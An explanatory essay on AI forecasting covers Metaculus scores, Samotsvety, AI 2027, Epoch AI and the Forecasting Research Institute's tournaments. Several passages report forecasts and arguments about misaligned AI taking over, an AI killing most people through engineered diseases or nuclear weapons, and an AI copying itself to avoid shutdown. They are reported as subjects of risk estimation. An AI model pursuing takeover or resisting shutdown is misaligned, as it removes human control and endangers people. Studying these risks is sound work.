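Metaculus staff also argued that 0.207 can be a respectable score on hard questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, because the event doesn't happen three times in ten. The staff simulated the 64 questions on the assumption that the community's probabilities were exactly right. Luck alone produced a score worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs, so the data are not strong evidence that the community was badly calibrated.

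That is good evidence that the forecasters weren't guessing at random, but it doesn't show that they knew much. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 71% or 29% would get about the same score. To get the overall score of 0.126, a calibrated forecaster would have to always say about 85% or 15%. Users had some ability to predict AI developments, but much less than they had on other subjects.

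The Metaculus community seems to have done better on questions with a number or a date for an answer. Metaculus' staff examined 88 of these, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users, using the continuous ranked probability score. For a date, this works roughly like splitting the forecast into many yes-or-no questions ("by 2027?", "by 2028?") and averaging their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, while a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole range scored 0.172.

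The difference is too large to explain by luck, but a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range can be easy to beat. If a question allows any answer from 0 to 1,000 and every informed person expects one between 100 and 200, they will all beat the even spread comfortably without knowing much about AI.

The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the plain community figure on these questions, scoring 0.103 against 0.096, and the gap was wider on the log score. A staff member explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions and that extremizing had made the overconfidence worse. Kokotajlo's review of the Good Judgment Project had warned of this.

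None of these scores measures the accuracy of the AGI dates. The AI categories also cover laws, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research topics, and the staff conceded that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. An even bigger obstacle is that few long-range forecasts could be checked. In March 2023, more than seven years after the site opened, only eight resolved yes-or-no questions on any subject had a forecast from five years before the answer.

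## From forecasting contests to AI forecasting groups: Samotsvety, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI

Anyone with an account can forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus, but Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, admits people mainly on their forecasting track records. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting contest that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2020. The contest later became INFER and then RAND's forecasting initiative.

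The contest ranked teams by a relative score, which compares their Brier scores with those of other forecasters on the same questions. Lower is better, and a typical forecaster scores about zero. Samotsvety scored −0.912 in 2020, against −0.062 for the second-best team. It also won comfortably in 2021, with −3.259 against −0.889 according to the group's current page. An older copy of the page lists −2.43 against −1.039, perhaps because some of that season's questions were still open.

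The founders then invited people with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Twelve of the sixteen members on the current page list a Brier score from that site, and all twelve scores are 18% to 37% below the median. But the group chose many of its members for scores like these, and an outstanding record usually includes some luck.

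### The 2022 forecast of AI risk

Over several weekly meetings, the members discussed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, Lifland published eleven members' answers to five questions. Three came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. In the table, "transformative AI" means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

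| Question | All 11 members | The 5 with little earlier involvement in EA | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers to each question, then took the geometric mean of the odds. If the remaining answers were 5%, 20% and 80%, their odds would be 1/19, 1/4 and 4, which multiply to 1/19. The cube root is about 0.37, or a probability of 27%, whereas a plain average would be 35%. Jaime Sevilla, the founder of Epoch AI, had argued for pooling forecasts this way in 2021.

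A reader asked why the group's 25% for an AI takeover was about ten times the Metaculus figure, which the reader put at 2–2.5%. Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. Anybody could join the site, and it rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions. Another reader pointed out that forecasters lose no points if they wrongly predict that the world won't end, so a low number is the safe choice for anyone who cares about their score.

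Lifland gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers either. In one well-known survey, the researchers gave very different answers about human-level machine intelligence and about the full automation of labour. Lifland took this as a sign that they hadn't thought very deeply about the subject, since forecasting it isn't their job.

Long study can also bias forecasters. Carlsmith argues in his report that the danger is real, and six of the eleven forecasters had been highly engaged in effective altruism (EA) before they joined. Lifland attributed part of the group's lean towards EA to members who had joined through social connections. Earlier involvement seems to explain some of the gap with Metaculus, but the other five still gave 14%, about six times the Metaculus figure. The members still disagreed after the reading, with answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland's own estimate was 35%,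 and he thought further reflection could take it anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Lifland also trusted Samotsvety more than he trusted the average superforecaster. He cited the contest results and two poor predictions by superforecasters, one of them about Covid cases. A reader who had followed the pandemic closely thought the Covid question had been easy and suspected that Lifland had picked an unrepresentative mistake. Lifland replied that missing an easy question makes the superforecasters look worse, and the reader conceded the point. A superforecaster in the same discussion agreed that superforecasters don't always try as hard as they could, because nobody rewards them for studying every question in depth.

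Picking out errors after the event is still a poor way to compare two groups. Lifland agreed that choosing the questions in advance would be better, and said he would welcome a tournament between the groups.

### Kokotajlo, Lifland and *AI 2027*

Lifland later joined the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo had become known for a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which gave his year-by-year predictions for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The post placed American restrictions on chip exports to China more than a year too late and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, was by then working with Kokotajlo. But OpenAI had hired Kokotajlo about a year after the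 post appeared, so an essay, rather than a forecasting contest ranking, led to his job there.

The new group's first large project was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research during 2027, until they far surpass people. In one ending, the leading company keeps racing, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its systems.

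The scenario drew on several people and habits from the rationalist sites. Thomas Larsen, another author, had worked on AI safety at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the drafts, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called him "probably a very large contributor to the success" of the scenario because he had made it much more engaging.

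Tournament forecasters give probabilities for many possible outcomes, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues followed a single course of events in detail. Every added detail makes such a story less likely. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems have in the story. He thought a specific guess was still worth making, because readers could say where they disagreed and build on it.

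Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem, because the story would have had too few extraordinary events. Lifland's example is a world with a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. The best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thought the finished scenario probably had too few surprises.

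The date in the title caused the most confusion. While the authors were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the page saying that their medians had been later than 2027.

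If these authors had changed their minds, they would have had to rewrite much of the story, whereas a Metaculus user can just move a slider. Lifland said that the forecasts of computing power came first and went almost directly into the scenario. He wrote the detailed forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed later, mostly explaining reasoning the authors had already used. The forecasts and the story therefore give each other less independent support than publishing them together might suggest.

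Some of the numbers were also wrong. Lifland credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous titotal, with finding problems in the timelines model, and the group changed the model in response to some of their points. He rejected titotal's broader view that this kind of modelling has little value.

Lifland gave several reasons for spending more than a year on a scenario. People often talked about an AI takeover without working through how it would happen, and a story can reach readers who would not finish an abstract argument. Writing also exposed gaps in the authors' thinking. They tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had much longer to solve alignment, but couldn't find a version in which the politics seemed realistic.

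He had won forecasting contests, but when AXRP's host asked what newcomers to AI forecasting should do, he suggested writing a critique of somebody else's work, as he had done with Carlsmith's report, and didn't recommend entering a contest.

### How the predictions have done

Although the scenario was a story, it contained checkable predictions, and the group checked them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

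The average combines very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a value that the leading company in the scenario had reached in June.

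The 65% also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories before averaging them. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete is either 104% or 66%, because the curve they originally published contained an error. They put every prediction and result in a public spreadsheet, so readers can redo the calculations. But in a tournament, someone else would have written and resolved the questions.

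The group also kept revising its forecasts. The dates below come from AXRP and from the group's updates, including the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and they refer to different milestones. An AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

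| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
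| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed how they estimated when an automated coder would arrive. They had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long a task would have to be to show that AI can replace programmers. Their preferred measure became how much AI speeds programmers up. They estimated how long the gain over the old speed takes to double and projected its growth forward. For example, an engineer who goes from 1.5 times the old speed to twice the old speed has doubled the gain from 0.5 to 1.

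On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to announce a much larger change. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2^0.8), which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation with 1.3 gives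 an AI multiplier of only about 1.2.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. That miss is a good reason to doubt the model, and Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why it was wrong. They used the same model for one of their new forecasts, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Half of those had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

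Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods used METR's estimate or information from Anthropic, so they could easily all be wrong together.

The post also called for a pause in frontier AI development. By then the group was openly arguing for policy. In July it had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario, in which governments delay superintelligence, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee. The group had moved its median dates later after *AI 2027* and reported that progress was slower than in that scenario, which counts against the reasonable worry that campaigners will prefer frightening dates.

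Nuño Sempere had moved from Samotsvety to Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for early signs of global catastrophes. In November 2026, Sentinel changed its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Its agreement with the AI Futures Project is some evidence for the forecast, but weaker evidence because Sempere and Lifland had learned to forecast AI in the same small team.

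### Epoch AI and its recruits

Epoch AI started by collecting data. In his first year at university in Madrid, Sevilla gave a talk on rationality and AI at his old high school. Pablo Villalobos, a pupil in the audience, later became his first volunteer. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, describes how the two spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data important AI models had used.

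Sevilla then put his doctorate on hold and advertised for more volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022 and decided in April to set up an organisation, Epoch AI. It planned to measure past trends in machine learning and use them in mathematical models of when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch AI worked closely with Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, two organisations with strong links to effective altruism.

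Of the seven founders, Tamay Besiroglu had the clearest connection to a forecasting site, having led strategy for Metaculus. He had also worked at MIT and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The others had backgrounds in subjects such as mathematics, physics and software engineering. Sevilla's rationality talk and his work on pooling forecasts connect the organisation to the culture of LessWrong, but he found his first colleagues by asking for volunteers rather than searching a leaderboard.

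Epoch AI's data is useful even to people who reject its forecasts. Henshall reports that the Dutch government and a scientific report for the British government both cited its work. Lawmakers can set thresholds for computing power without agreeing on when AGI will come, but they need to know how much computing power existing models used. Sevilla disagreed with the perspective of *AI 2027* but pointed out that it also relied heavily on Epoch AI's research.

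One of the organisation's own models gave a 50% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2033. In 2024, however, its staff members' predictions for such a change ranged from a decade to a century away.

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil both worked at Epoch AI. Barnett had a public forecasting record from the bet he and Besiroglu had offered, and he wrote one of Metaculus's questions on AGI. Erdil had been an active forecaster on Metaculus. In 2025 the two left with Besiroglu to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy. Sevilla stayed at Epoch AI and assured people online that he wasn't moving to Mechanize.

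People from this small community now want nearly opposite things. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause, while the founders of Mechanize are trying to speed up automation. Sevilla, who started Epoch AI partly to gather more evidence about the dangers of AI, has become more sceptical of those dangers.

They disagree about dates as well. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of a very similar milestone a year earlier. Practice at forecasting evidently doesn't settle such questions. Both sides can state their disagreement precisely, but they still have to decide how much they can infer about the next few years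 from the recent acceleration.

### Did the contests find the talent?

In an online discussion of whether effective altruists should keep funding forecasting contests, one defender cited careers like Lifland's as a reason to continue. Joel Becker was once the top trader on Manifold, and later joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland helped make *AI 2027*. Peter Wildeford, who had once invited LessWrong readers to join the Good Judgment Project, started Rethink Priorities. On this view, a contest can be worth funding even if nobody uses the forecasts, because funders and employers can use the results to decide whom to trust.

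A critic asked whether any of these people had received an opportunity because of their rankings, and guessed that the list showed only "positive selection". Able people tend to do well both in contests and at work, so Becker and Lifland might have had much the same careers without the contests.

A lawyer then answered the question from personal experience, writing that there was "no way" they could have become involved with Epoch AI without being one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. They had since co-written an Epoch AI report on how fast companies could expand robot production. The critic objected that the lawyer had only used a forecasting record to get a job making forecasts. The lawyer replied that most of the report was research and data collection, which require other skills.

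The critic's objection matters less for the growth of AI forecasting than for finding people for work of every kind, because the path in question here is from a contest into more forecasting. The lawyer's account is one person's opinion of what would otherwise have happened, but it is quite believable, since a law degree would not normally lead to a report on robot factories.

The lawyer also mentioned the hedge fund Bridgewater's yearly contest on Metaculus, apparently meant to find recruits at universities where it would not usually look. Some top students had received internships, though the lawyer didn't know whether their forecasts had influenced the decision. The critic agreed that contests are an acceptable way to find talent, but said that few organisations had used them for it. Hedge funds can also hire good forecasters, which does not obviously benefit a philanthropist.

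Most members of Samotsvety had not gone into AI forecasting full time, despite the group's exceptional records, according to profiles that mostly date from 2023. The membership is a fairer sample than a list of successes, which leaves out contest winners who did not change careers. Molly Hickman had moved from a data company to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, but she had already worked on evaluating crowd predictions. Juan Cambeiro was an analyst for Metaculus. Other members worked in finance or biosecurity, or were studying for degrees.

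The new organisations also did not recruit mainly from contests. The AI Futures Project lists seven staff members, and only Lifland's biography mentions a forecasting ranking, second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's initiative. Several of the others came from AI safety or policy groups. Lifland's ranking has at least served as a credential. When Alexander introduced the *AI 2027* team to his readers, he began his description of Lifland by calling him a superforecaster who ranked first at RAND.

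It is less clear that the credential identifies people who will be right about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. An employer who chose AI forecasters purely on their geopolitical records would have done badly over that period. Lifland had also spent years studying AI, which his ranking doesn't measure.

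Comparing forecasters who narrowly earned a title with those who narrowly missed it would be more informative than any list of careers. The two groups should be almost equally skilled, so if those with the title moved into AI work more often, the title itself probably helped them do so. The superforecaster label would suit such a study well because the Good Judgment Project's cut-off was arbitrary.

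## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: trained forecasters against AI specialists

In 2022, the year Samotsvety published its forecasts of AI risk, Tetlock's research team asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts similar questions. The superforecasters had excellent records, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or long-run risks in general, and most had never competed as forecasters.

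The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock founded with Josh Rosenberg and others, published the results in 2023 and has followed them up since. Tetlock wanted to know how much human judgement is worth on subjects that some sceptics had "written off as inherently indeterminate", as he wrote in the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

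### Recruits, teams and prizes

In that notice, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare three hours a week for three or four months. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy. They also approached university departments, company research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, then screened several hundred applicants by their publications and careers.

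Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many AI researchers have little contact with that movement, so the experts' answers are a poor guide to what the whole field believed.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could win prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

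Forecasts about years as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so for anything beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they get. The hope is that predicting a careful group's answers takes much the same thought as predicting the event, but it may only require knowing the group. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say, but they were no better than the experts at guessing what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

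### The size of the gap

In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of people die within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. These are the median forecasts of the chance that AI causes each one.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
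| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. The experts' medians come from only about 30 people. Samotsvety, whose members also had outstanding records in forecasting contests, had given a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. A takeover need not kill anybody, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's, but it is hard to believe that skill at forecasting contests pushes people towards any particular answer.

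Much of the argument was about logistics. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, while everybody else would be fighting back. The other side listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would ever hand critical systems over to AI. Some thought this would look too risky, while others thought it would be too efficient to resist.

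Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of the tournament, neither the trained forecasters nor the AI specialists had materially changed the other group's views.

Several participants blamed the format. The experts and superforecasters had already been taking part for months when they met, and nobody was required to keep posting. About half the experts dropped out at some point, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant kept wanting to set up calls and couldn't remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread.

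### Eight more weeks with 22 people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, this time adding video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants read background material, argued, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

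The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Persuasion therefore doesn't explain the whole drop.

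One complaint about the study is that the institute picked these people because they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried participants, who were experts. People with strong, well-rehearsed opinions are probably the hardest to persuade, so one shouldn't conclude that argument would fail with undecided people. The 0.12% and 20% figures also aren't estimates of what superforecasters and AI experts generally think. The selection makes more sense given that the institute wanted to find out what the disagreement consisted of.

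Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement wasn't mainly a misunderstanding. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried group 40% that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also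 put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI doing something dangerous.

Participants then searched for "cruxes", the questions that would be answered by 2030 and shift people's views the most. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

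An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why so little would change. A sceptic starts at 1% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of getting a worrying answer. That answer would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.4%. The question is very informative for this person because bad news would more than triple their estimate, but the estimate would still be far below 20%.

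### How the forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of those were about what AI could do. MATH is a set of competition math problems, QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages, and MMLU is the set of multiple-choice exams also used in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. The percentages come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

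| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability was about the same as Christiano's earlier one, and the superforecasters' was well below it. The four results favour the experts' picture of AI progress, but they aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the odds of about 65 to 1 that come from multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent.

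Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, partly because worse forecasts about climate technology offset the experts' lead on AI. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air were also less accurate. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which happened to make them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This is some reason not to credit the AI experts with special insight, since they may just have had the enthusiasm specialists commonly have for their own subject, at a time when AI was booming.

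Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

Rosenberg wrote in 2026 that experts and superforecasters "often underestimate AI progress" on benchmarks, and that their accuracy had underwhelmed him. He thought documenting the error was useful, but he would rather have been able to tell people which experts to trust.

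A good record in forecasting politics therefore didn't keep superforecasters from being badly wrong about AI benchmarks. Those errors don't show that they were wrong about catastrophe. Someone who expected AI to be bad at mathematics until 2035 could still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity, and the Olympiad result doesn't make the argument about remote villages any stronger or weaker. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their long-term risk estimates, the correlations were all close to zero.

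The missed benchmarks do undermine one reason for a low estimate, the belief that advanced AI is a long way off. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants what their estimates would be if they knew that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Based on these answers, a superforecaster who has since become convinced that AGI is near should have roughly quadrupled their estimate, though the experts' median would still be six times as high.

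More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of past impacts. Extinction by AI has no similar past events or well-tested theory to draw on, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is on events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government owes people reasons they can examine before it restricts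 what they do, and they don't count a forecaster's hunch as such a reason, however precise it looks. They prefer policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates.

If humanity is still here in 2100, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' median extinction risk of 0.38% over the specialists' 3%, favouring it by odds of about 1.03 to 1. Outcomes from a hundred civilisations like ours would be more informative. The chance that all of them survived would be about 5% if each faced a 3% risk, and 68% if each faced a 0.38% risk.

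The format of the question may also have affected the forecasts. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, most of whom had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could change the medians a lot, and the tournament didn't test for one.

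Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, offers a modest defence of the forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks it is much harder to disagree about these risks without a reference set of probabilities, which lets people say that they are much more or less worried than the forecasters and that the forecasters have missed something. Scott Alexander's case for made-up numbers is similar. A government still has to decide how much to spend on a risk even if it declines to estimate it.

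One sceptic in the 2023 study said policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". Similarly, Hadshar reports that when both groups in the tournament were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, they gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought the risk from AI was low.

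This helps with cheap policies. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's roughly eight billion people would mean 800 million deaths, so a 2.13% chance amounts to 17 million expected deaths and a 12% chance to 96 million. Either would justify a lot of safety research. But a long halt to AI development would be enormously costly and could also delay medical advances. Someone might reasonably support a halt if the risk were 12% but oppose it at 2%, or at the later study's 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right for decisions like this, because they depend on which group is correct and the forecasts can't yet settle them.

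Rosenberg says the tournament helped prompt Open Philanthropy to fund better AI benchmarks, because forecasters expected models to reach the top scores on most existing ones within a few years. This is his best public example of the tournament's influence, and it doesn't depend on the extinction figures.

### LEAP

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's experts, and the panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Sarma and colleagues think surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

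Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that the wording of a question in the first report made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, leaving no option for anyone who expected less than the "slow" scenario. Progress since then has made that omission less serious.

The institute also made a mistake in initially reporting the answers as the chance of each scenario happening, when it had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each one. Forecasters could be sure that a fifth of the panel would call progress rapid and still give a rapid scenario almost no chance, because nearly everyone would call progress rapid if it really were. After readers complained, the institute corrected both the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

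The panel has also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

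The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In LEAP's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These were seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

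Even so, the panel's dates for AGI are far later than those of the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May, defines AGI as a system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median year for it is 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

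The superforecasters' median year was 2047. They also gave an earlier median than the experts, 2028 against 2030, for when AI would reliably finish software tasks that take a person eight hours. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the ratings of superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, twice the experts' rise. Nine months of AI progress seem to have done more to bring the two groups together than four months of argument did in 2022, though this scale measures AI's importance rather than the risk of catastrophe.

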